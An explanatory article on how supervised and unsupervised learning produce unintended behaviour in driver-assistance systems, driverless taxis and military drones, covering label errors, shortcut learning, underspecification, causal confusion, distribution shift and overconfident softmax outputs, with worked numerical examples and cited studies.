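# Supervised and unsupervised learning as sources of unintended behaviour in vehicles and weapons

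## What do supervised and unsupervised learning do in a vehicle or a weapon?

Supervised and unsupervised learning are two methods of machine learning, in which engineers fit a program's behaviour to data. In supervised learning, each example in the data comes with the desired answer, called a label. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the program finds groups, typical patterns or compact descriptions in them. Manufacturers use both methods in driver-assistance systems, driverless taxis, drones and military intelligence software. Some of these systems brake when nothing is in the way, miss a person or pick the wrong object, although nobody programmed them to and no part has broken. Unintended behaviour is an action of the whole system that neither its designers nor its operators wanted.

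*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car firms, contrasts learned components with ordinary software. A learned component is a part of a larger system that gets its behaviour from training. Data essentially determine what it does, whereas instructions essentially determine what a classical algorithm does.

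### Training

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, often millions or billions of them. A camera image enters as a grid of pixel values. The model combines these values with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and an output comes out, for instance a probability that the image contains a pedestrian. The weights usually start at random, so the first outputs are worthless. Training then repeats four steps:

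1. The training program feeds the model a batch of examples.
2. It compares the outputs with the labels and computes one number, the loss, which is large when outputs and labels lie far apart.
3. It calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. This slope is the gradient.
4. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

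Each adjustment changes a weight *w* to *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 that a photograph shows a pedestrian, and the photograph does show one. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If later adjustments raise the probability to 0.9, the loss for that photograph falls to about 0.11. The procedure lowers the average loss over the training examples without any description of a pedestrian, and any weights that do this are acceptable.

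Engineers then stop training, freeze the weights and install the model. Delseny and colleagues analyse only systems that finish learning before they enter service, which they considered a reasonable first step towards certification. A car with frozen weights does not learn from its own mistakes on the road, so it improves only with the next release. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026) says it picks out driving that needs refinement, labels the relevant data, retrains its models and validates them in simulation. In war, this cycle can be short. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, the team behind a network of Ukrainian acoustic sensors needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone,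 and then upgrades all the sensors remotely.

### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, the training data are pairs of an input and a desired answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to bring its function as close as possible to the unknown function that relates inputs to answers. The task is classification if the answers are categories, such as car, cyclist or tank, and regression if they are continuous quantities, such as distance. Detection combines the two, since the model predicts a box around each object by regression and a category for the object by classification.

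People do not have to write the labels by hand. In trajectory prediction, the label is the path a road user actually took over the next few seconds, which comes from a recording. In imitation learning, the label is what a human driver did. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of a network that takes in a camera image, measurements from the car and a high-level command, and outputs a driving action. Labels can also come from another model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car in real time, then distils them into smaller "student" models for the vehicle.

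A Ukrainian weapon module called ZIR uses the same method. CSIS describes it as a computer and camera about the size of a bar of soap, which fits almost any strike drone and carries a recognition model trained on open-source data. The model's categories include infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. Combat now supplies much larger training sets. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on such footage. The news agency УНН reported in *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ* (2026) that more than 100 Ukrainian companies are training models on combat data to detect Shahed-type attack drones.

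### Unsupervised learning

Clustering is the simplest kind of unsupervised learning. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points, and a clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together. Each group is a candidate object, which the algorithm does not have to identify. Anomaly detection uses a description of typical data and gives a high score to any input that fits it badly. In a car, it can flag a failing sensor or a camera image unlike those in the training data.

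Self-supervised pretraining takes its answers from the data themselves. For example, the training program hides part of an image and adjusts the weights until the model can fill the gap. The resulting model encodes shapes and textures in a useful form, and engineers then train it further on a smaller labelled set. Developers of driving models often start from general image models that have been pretrained in some way. Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, built theirs on pretrained vision transformers, a common type of image network, and added one component that generates candidate trajectories and another that scores them. The scoring component is trained by supervised learning to match the output of a reference scorer. Many systems mix the two kinds of learning in this way.

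The clearest military example in the CSIS study is the analysis of text. Ukrainian forces collect more intercepted Russian communications, soldiers' chat messages and civilians' reports than analysts can read in time. Topic modelling, an unsupervised technique, groups such messages by words that tend to occur together, which reveals patterns that nobody defined beforehand.

Reinforcement learning, another method, changes a model's weights according to rewards and penalties for its actions. Waymo uses it in simulation, in addition to training its models on recorded driving.

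### From a sensor frame to the brakes

The traditional design of a self-driving car splits the task into perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a single frame (one camera image and one lidar sweep from the same instant) shows a cyclist 40 metres ahead.

Perception begins with detection, in which a learned model outputs a box, a category such as "cyclist" and a confidence score such as 0.93. A written rule then usually discards boxes that score below some minimum. Tracking links the remaining box to boxes from earlier frames to obtain the cyclist's speed and direction. Engineers have long used written formulas for tracking, although learned trackers exist.

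Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds, commonly as several possible paths, each with a probability. This stage is usually learned because it has to capture social conventions as well as physics, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out. The planner then compares candidate paths for the car and picks one. In older systems, engineers wrote the scoring rules by hand, assigning penalty points for passing close or braking hard. Control converts the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure, mostly with hand-written formulas. The sequence repeats when a new frame arrives a fraction of a second later.

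Each stage uses the output of the previous one. If the detector misses the cyclist, even a planner with no errors will treat the lane as free. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists this accumulation of errors among the main weaknesses of the modular design. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that engineers may tune a detector to a score that has little to do with what the planner needs. Missing a pedestrian on a distant pavement can affect such a score as much as missing one directly in front of the car.

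### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with one network. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines it as a single neural network that maps sensor observations to actions or planned trajectories. Tesla made the best-known switch. According to the company's release note, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, one network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. InsideEVs reported that Elon Musk said during a demonstration that no line of code in the new version says there is a roundabout. Highway driving followed in late September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

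Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, uses "end-to-end" to describe how a system is trained, not how its network is structured. A system with separate modules still qualifies if the gradient runs back through all of them. If the last module proposes a path that differs from the recorded one, training changes the weights of the perception module too. Waymo's system has three such modules. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. The third predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories.

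Learned modules largely exchange lists of numbers, in a format that emerged from training. Waymo also keeps some readable outputs, such as objects and road layout, so that engineers can check them. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, concedes in the same article that the old modular approach was much easier to debug, but says that "codifying human values was really difficult".

Some learned driving systems still have written limits. NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end driving software with a parallel classical safety system, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* (2026). Waymo runs a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, but that layer is itself partly learned, so the learned driver and the written safeguard are not fully distinct. Most of these descriptions come from the companies, which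 have commercial reasons to stress their differences. According to Understanding AI, the real differences are probably smaller than the companies suggest.

### Weapons and targeting software

Weapons have been slower than vehicles to adopt machine learning. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Mary Cummings (2026), an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, judges that the "vast majority" of AI in weapons is still rule-based, with significant efforts under way to add neural networks. She gives no count, and militaries publish little data that outsiders could use to make one. Figures from Ukraine for 2024 are consistent with her judgement. The country built nearly 2 million drones that year, and its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, or about one for every 200 built.

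The share has probably risen since. In September 2026 InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026) cited a Ukrainian defence ministry statement that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry had also tested seven drone designs against a moving, lightly armoured target. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and strike with no pilot at the controls. Six of the seven did this at least twice in three attempts. The ministry says a person still decides whether to use the weapon.

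The chain in such a drone resembles the one in a car. On the way to the target area, the drone can navigate without satellite positioning by matching camera images of roads and rivers against stored satellite pictures, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), which draws on ministry material. Near the target, recognition software detects objects in the video, classifies them and tracks them from frame to frame. The guidance system then steers the drone towards the target. ZIR uses a learned recognition model but navigates with ArduPilot, a conventional open-source autopilot. According to CSIS, the module can lock on from a kilometre away and hit a target moving at up to 64 km/h.

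Drones advertised as having machine vision differ in how much their software does. In many, the operator picks the target, and the software is used only to stay locked on to it if jamming cuts the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted in June that drones of this kind could not tell targets apart by themselves. An error in such a drone means that the lock is lost or shifts, while a drone that also selects its target can pick the wrong kind of object.

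Other military software only advises people. Griselda, a Ukrainian platform in the CSIS study, transcribes intercepted conversations, extracts names and places, links them in a graph and puts the results on a shared military map. Drone operators can then send a drone to the marked spot to check. CSIS expected such tools to soon propose ranked lists of targets. A person takes the last step, but the information they receive has already passed through several models, and a mistranscribed place name looks the same on the map as a correct one.

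### Wrong outputs, faults and harmful events

Accident investigators and machine-learning researchers use the word "error" differently, which causes much confusion about these systems. A wrong output is a model's answer that does not match the world, such as "no object" for a frame with a cyclist in it. Wrong outputs are routine. A detector that processes ten frames a second and is right in 99.9 per cent of them still produces 36 wrong outputs an hour, though it corrects most of them in the next frame.

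Delseny and colleagues, following the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, define a fault as the established or presumed cause of a change in a system's state that may lead to failure. A failure means that the system no longer performs its intended function. A cracked lens and a wrong sign in a line of code are both faults. In a learned component, possible faults include mislabelled examples, a kind of scene absent from the data, or a requirement that nobody wrote down.

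A wrong output does not prove that anything of this sort is present. The same white paper explains that a trained model can differ from the ideal one for three reasons. There may be no setting of its weights that reproduces the ideal function exactly, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training may not find the best available setting. These differences are inherent in the method, so a model can give wrong answers even when every part works as built.

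A harmful event is an injury, a death or damage to property. It can happen without any wrong output, as when someone steps into the road too late for any brakes to stop the car in time. A wrong output can also arise late in the chain. Cummings distinguishes crashes that begin in perception from those in which the car sensed the scene correctly but planned badly. A wrong output leads to harm through the behaviour of the whole system, and the result depends largely on the surroundings. If a car brakes hard for a shadow on an empty road, its behaviour is unintended but hurts nobody. With a lorry close behind, the same braking can cause a collision.

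## Why does a model that scores well in testing still learn the wrong thing?

Developers usually collect one large set of examples, split it at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. A good test score shows that the model did more than memorise its training examples. However, both parts come from the same roads, cameras and labellers, so they share the same gaps and mistakes, and a model can pass the test despite having learned something its designers did not intend. The error is already in the model's weights when it passes, and distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, often reveals it later.

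### Averages and rare cases

Most supervised training follows a principle called empirical risk minimisation. In the notation of Varshney and Alemzadeh's *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), training looks for the model *h* with the lowest value of

R_emp(*h*) = (1/*m*) · Σ L(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *m* is the number of training examples, *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is its label and L is the loss. The formula averages the loss over all the examples, giving each the same weight, 1/*m*, however serious a mistake on it would be. Varshney and Alemzadeh object that the loss is an abstract distance between prediction and label and does not measure injury or death. They add that the case for minimising an average depends on having a very large number of trials. A real system operates in a limited number of situations, and its losses in those can be much higher than the average.

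In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Suppose a data set has 1,000,000 frames, and 200 of them show a person pushing a bicycle. A model that is wrong on all 200 and right on the rest scores 99.98 per cent. Another model recognises all 200 but makes 300 harmless mistakes elsewhere, so it scores 99.97 per cent and ranks lower.

The training procedure has the same bias. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01 on each of the 200 frames. The logarithmic loss on each one is then about 4.6, and together they add 0.0009 to the average loss. Perfect answers on all 200 frames would remove that 0.0009, but raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.990 to 0.991 on the other 999,800 frames lowers the average by slightly more, 0.0010.

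A smaller test can miss the problem altogether. A random sample of 10,000 frames contains, on average, two of the 200 that show people pushing bicycles, and about one sample in seven contains none. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that safety-critical cases are often rarer than others, so even a representative training set may have too few of them. Engineers can give these frames more weight in training, or report the model's score on them separately, but only if somebody has thought to make them a category.

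### Wrong and missing labels

The formula treats every label as the truth. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked this assumption on ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used trained models to flag examples whose labels looked improbable. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they judged a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The average error rate was at least 3.3 per cent, and could be higher because nobody checked the examples that the models had not flagged. In the validation set of ImageNet, the standard collection for image classification, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong, or nearly 6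 per cent.

Correcting these labels did not change the ranking of the models on ImageNet, but larger models reproduced the wrong labels on the mislabelled images more often than smaller ones. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18, a small image network, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabelled images became 6 per cent more common. In that case, a developer with only the original labels would install the worse model.

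In driving data, the most serious error is a missing label. A detector learns that everything without a box is background, so if a labeller overlooks a motorcycle, training penalises the model for detecting it. In testing, the same omission makes a correct detection count as a false positive. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) looked for such omissions in a public data set from the ride-hailing company Lyft and an internal one at a vehicle research centre. Leading commercial vendors had labelled both. The researchers' software searched for unlabelled objects that had a plausible size and speed and that a trained detector followed consistently over several frames.

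The researchers found labelling errors in 32 of 46 Lyft scenes. They also checked one 15-second internal scene exhaustively and found that the labellers had never marked 24 of the visible objects. The software found 18 of these. One error was a missed motorcycle close to the car, which was visible for less than a second between other vehicles and which the centre's own auditors had also overlooked. The Lyft figure counts scenes with at least one error, so it does not give the share of objects that labellers miss.

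*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measures how many objects were left unlabelled in two older collections of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. For the study, people marked every visible object again, and at least 11 annotators judged what each one was. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60 per cent, from 39,597 to 63,348. Much of this increase comes from small objects and from regions that KITTI marks "don't care", where the original labellers left objects out on purpose. When the count is limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, the missing ones amount to 2.4 per cent of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6 per cent in Cityscapes.

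Three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels had scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 in average precision, a standard measure that counts both misses and false detections, but on the new labels they all scored about 27. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29 to 39 and overtook them. The three trained on KITTI had apparently learned to copy its labelling habits as well as to recognise objects. Software does not yet find label errors reliably. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrian labels by Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, found that even the best automatic methods missed up to 66 per cent of the errors.

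End-to-end driving models depend less on hand-drawn boxes, since their main label is the path a human driver took. A clumsy or inconsistent manoeuvre therefore acts as a wrong label. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) identifies such noisy demonstrations as a cause of lane departures in these models, and describes a model trained mainly on the outputs of perception instead.

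### Shortcuts

A model can also learn the wrong thing when every label is correct. It may rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the designers meant the model to use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

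At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Neither the training data nor a test with similar pictures can show that shape is the right one. A model that has learned a shortcut can therefore pass the test, unlike an overfitted model, which fits peculiarities of its training examples and fails on the test set.

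Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real case from medicine. A model that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. They argue that larger data sets do not remove the opportunities for such shortcuts, because many come from regularities in the world, such as cows usually standing on grass.

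In end-to-end driving models, the best-documented shortcut is relying on the car's own motion. Many planners receive the car's speed and recent movement as well as camera images. Developers often test them by comparing the planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording. A car mostly continues what it was doing over a few seconds, so its motion alone predicts the path well. According to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), Li and colleagues removed the perception input from such planners, and their scores on nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives, hardly changed. A low error on this test therefore does not show that a planner uses its camera images. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the shortcut to the usual network design, which gives the planning module direct access to the car's motion, and proposes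 processing the scene separately.

### The tank story

The most famous example of a shortcut is a military story that probably never happened. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version. US Army researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a network on half of each set, and it classifies the remaining photographs perfectly. The Pentagon then runs its own tests, and the network does no better than chance. All the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

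Nobody has found an original report of the tank story. The earliest printed version that people discussing it could trace is a 1992 paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. Jeff Kaufman notes in the blog post *Detecting Tanks* that the Dreyfuses call the story a "legend" and give no source. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many other versions, which contradict each other on almost every point. They are set anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network picks up clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed.

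The tank story probably began with a question from an audience member. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in an email that, about half a century earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks in photographs. He suggested to the speaker that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone confirmed this. The essay connects the talk with Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall's project to recognise tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army in the early 1960s. Kanal later wrote that their method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A preliminary study for the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, which makes Fredkin's explanation less likely.

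The essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely vary the brightness of training images at random and start from models pretrained on millions of varied pictures, so a pure brightness detector would be hard to produce by accident. The essay cites a 2011 experiment in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent when researchers tested it on a different image collection, which suggests that it had still learned something about cars. These are good reasons to stop telling the story as fact, but they do not rule out subtler shortcuts, such as the hospital token or the car's own speed, which random changes of brightness leave intact.

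### Underspecification

If several rules fit the data equally well, chance can decide which one a model learns. The chance comes from the starting weights and the order of the training examples, which are both random and fixed by a number called the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good test scores. Such models may behave very differently in use.

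"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with the same data and settings but different seeds. The copies were then tested on ordinary images and on distorted versions of them. The paper also describes the same experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. These copies differed only in the final stage of training.

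| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |

The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations between copies. The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images. A copy's score on ordinary images gave little indication of its score on distorted ones. BiT, the larger model, was more accurate throughout, but its copies' scores also varied far more on some distortions than on ordinary images. Even on ordinary images, copies with nearly equal scores often gave different answers. Any two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16 per cent of these images on average, and any two copies of BiT on about 6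 per cent.

A manufacturer that retrains a model on the same data can change which mistakes it makes, even if the test score stays the same. The problem has persisted since 2020. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats differences between seeds in medical imaging as a reason to demand stronger evidence before calling one model better than another. In robotics, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained controllers for a cheap robot arm on recordings of a person performing the task. With 100 recordings, one seed of a controller called Diffusion Policy succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in none. With 200 recordings, the first seed succeeded in 3 and the second in 7. But when the researchers retested the controller that had scored 7 six days later, it succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts, so part of the difference between seeds is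 noise from small tests.

Evidence on how driving models vary between training runs is limited because each additional copy requires a full run. *MOVER* (2026) trained its planner with three seeds and tested each version on 220 simulated routes. For its nuScenes results, it gives one value per configuration and cautions against interpreting differences of a few millimetres between separately trained models. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) reports a single trained version, citing the resources a full evaluation requires. Results from a single training run describe one set of weights, and another run with the same recipe might produce a model with different weaknesses.

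### Causal confusion

Models that imitate human drivers are prone to a shortcut in which they treat a consequence of the driver's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A camera films the road and also the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a model can reach a low loss by braking when the light is on and ignoring pedestrians. On the road, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so a model that relies on the light never starts braking. A model trained without a view of the dashboard would have to learn to brake for the pedestrian, and would drive better despite having less information.

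An ordinary test does not expose the mistake because the held-out recordings also come from a human driver, so the light still coincides with braking. Once the model drives, its own actions determine its next inputs.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, they printed a small symbol on the screen that showed the player's previous action. Networks trained with the symbol matched held-out recordings well but usually played worse than networks trained without it. In Pong, the network with the symbol had the lower error on the recordings. For driving, they cite Wang and colleagues' results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two otherwise identical networks learned from the same kind of images, but only one also received the car's past positions.

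| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with the better test score collided nearly twice as often. The collision counts vary widely, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but that network also did worse on distance and interventions.

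Experiments can separate causes from consequences when recordings cannot. If somebody switched on the dashboard light, a human driver would not brake, so the light does not cause braking. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the versions act and comparing their results. Letting the versions act requires a simulator or a place where they can fail safely.

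Researchers still regard causal confusion as an open problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. One form is inertia, where a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Another is the copycat problem, where a model that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. The paper notes that the only general remedy so far is to have an expert correct the model while it acts, which is expensive. Otherwise, each form has needed its own remedy. In the robot controller the paper examines, copying an input reproduces part of the desired answer exactly, so no amount of extra data would discourage the shortcut. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* considers causal confusion the main reason pure imitation models drive badly in simulation. The survey *Vision-Language-Action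 Models for Autonomous Driving* adds that it makes them less reliable in rare events, where a familiar cue is least likely to help.

Some developers hope that models which reason in words before acting will avoid the problem. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this on five open vision-language models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights, using videos of road accidents. They trained one version of each model to describe the scene and choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. A second version first had to explain what would have prevented the accident. In the largest model, this step raised the share of accidents that it recognised from 48 to 72 per cent. But its accuracy on videos without an accident fell from 53 to 29 per cent, so it had mostly become more likely to report an accident in any video. The models also chose to stop or slow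 down more often. The researchers then masked objects in the accident videos. People changed their decision only when the object that had caused the accident disappeared, while the models changed theirs about as often when an irrelevant object disappeared as when the cause did.

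## Why is a model confidently wrong about things it was not trained on?

Let P be the distribution of situations in the training data, and Q the distribution of situations in use. P(*x*) is the share of training examples that show situation *x*, and Q(*x*) is its share on the road or the battlefield. A model *h* has an average loss under each:

R_P(*h*) = Σ P(*x*) · L(*h*(*x*), *y*)

R_Q(*h*) = Σ Q(*x*) · L(*h*(*x*), *y*)

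Both sums run over all possible situations, and *y* is the correct answer. Training lowers R_P, and a test on held-out examples from the same collection estimates R_P, but safety in use depends on R_Q.

If the training and test data contain no snow, P(*x*) is zero for every snowy scene, and the model's errors there add nothing to R_P. Suppose a model is wrong on 1 per cent of scenes without snow and on every scene with snow. Its error rate in testing is 1 per cent, the same as if it handled snow perfectly. In a region where a fifth of all driving takes place in snow, its error rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100, or 20.8 per cent.

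A model trained without snowy scenes still returns an answer for one, because it can compute an output from any grid of pixel values. Training fitted its weights to other scenes, so the answer depends on how the fitted function happens to behave on inputs unlike them.

### Changes in appearance, frequency and kind

A change of appearance alters the sensor data but leaves the objects and the correct answers the same. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) measured the effects of such changes on driving models in a simulator built from recorded drives, varying the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users separately. Moving from rural to urban roads and from day to night reduced performance most, by about 31 per cent each. Replacing cars with other road users such as animals reduced it by about 10 per cent, and moderate rain by about 7 per cent. The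 effects did not simply add up when changes were combined. Some pairs partly offset each other, while a change of season combined with a change from day to night was especially harmful.

The angle of the sensor matters too. For *SpaceNet MVOI* (2019), a public data set, a satellite photographed the same area around Atlanta from 27 angles within five minutes, so the light and the buildings hardly changed between pictures. *Road Network and Travel Time Extraction from Multiple Look Angles* (2020) describes a model that learned to find roads from a single view, 7 degrees from vertical. It worked reasonably well up to about 25 degrees, but its score fell steeply beyond that. For building outlines, the same paper cites a 91 per cent drop in score between a vertical view and one at 53 degrees. Part of that loss is unavoidable because tall buildings hide others at such angles.

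After a change of frequency, each kind of object looks as it did in training but is more or less common. Suppose half the vehicles in a data set are military, and a classifier labels 95 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the civilian ones "military". In testing, 95 per cent of its "military" labels are correct. The classifier is then used in a town where one vehicle in a hundred is military. Among 10,000 vehicles, it labels 95 of the 100 military ones "military", but it also gives that label to 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Only 95 of its 590 "military" labels, or 16 per cent, are correct.

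The third change is the appearance of an object that belongs to none of the model's classes, so the correct answer is not among those the model can give.

### How softmax produces high confidence

The last layer of a typical classifier produces a raw score *s* for each class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

Suppose the classes are car, cyclist and pedestrian, and a loose horse on the road produces scores of 6, 2 and 1.

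1. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7.
2. It adds the results, which gives 413.5.
3. It divides each result by this sum. The car gets 97.6 per cent, the cyclist 1.8 and the pedestrian 0.7.

The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding, which leaves no share for "none of these". The 97.6 per cent depends only on how the car's score compares with the other two, not on how closely the horse resembles a car. If every score were 10 points lower, at −4, −8 and −9, the probabilities would be the same, because the common factor e^(−10) cancels.

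Unfamiliar input can also make the scores more extreme. Each score is usually a weighted sum of features that earlier layers extract from the image. If an unusual image produces the same pattern of features at twice the strength, the scores roughly double to 12, 4 and 2, and the probability of a car rises to 99.96 per cent. Training without such images does nothing to prevent this.

Adding an "unknown" class helps only with the kinds of unknown object that somebody has collected and labelled. Many detectors give each class a separate probability instead of using softmax, so every probability can be low. The detector may then treat the horse as background and report no object to the planner. Some developers add a monitor that flags unfamiliar input, for instance by using an unsupervised model to estimate how common such input was in training, though these monitors also have weaknesses.

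### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions to which it gives a confidence of *p*, a share *p* is correct, for every value of *p*. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

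ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin *b*, N is the total number of predictions, acc_b is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 95 per cent confidence and gets 57 right, then makes 40 at 70 per cent confidence and gets 20 right. The first bin contributes nothing because its accuracy equals its confidence, and the second contributes 0.4 × 0.2, so the error is 0.08.

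A model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is well calibrated in a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days, but cannot say which days will be wet. A model that is well calibrated on one distribution also may not be on another. In the town with few military vehicles, reports that were correct 95 per cent of the time in testing are correct only 16 per cent of the time.

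*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested how calibration changes when satellite and aerial images get worse. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. All but one were pretrained. The researchers then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

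| Average accuracy | Clean images | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

At grade 5 the cloud covers the whole image, so much of the drop in accuracy occurs because the image contains less information. A well-calibrated model would have reported low confidence on such images. The average calibration error was below 4 percentage points on clean images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 32 to 82 points depending on the encoder, almost always because confidence was too high. The encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Their features changed less as the images deteriorated, which may have kept the classifier's confidence high, but Lehmann and colleagues stress that this link is only a correlation.

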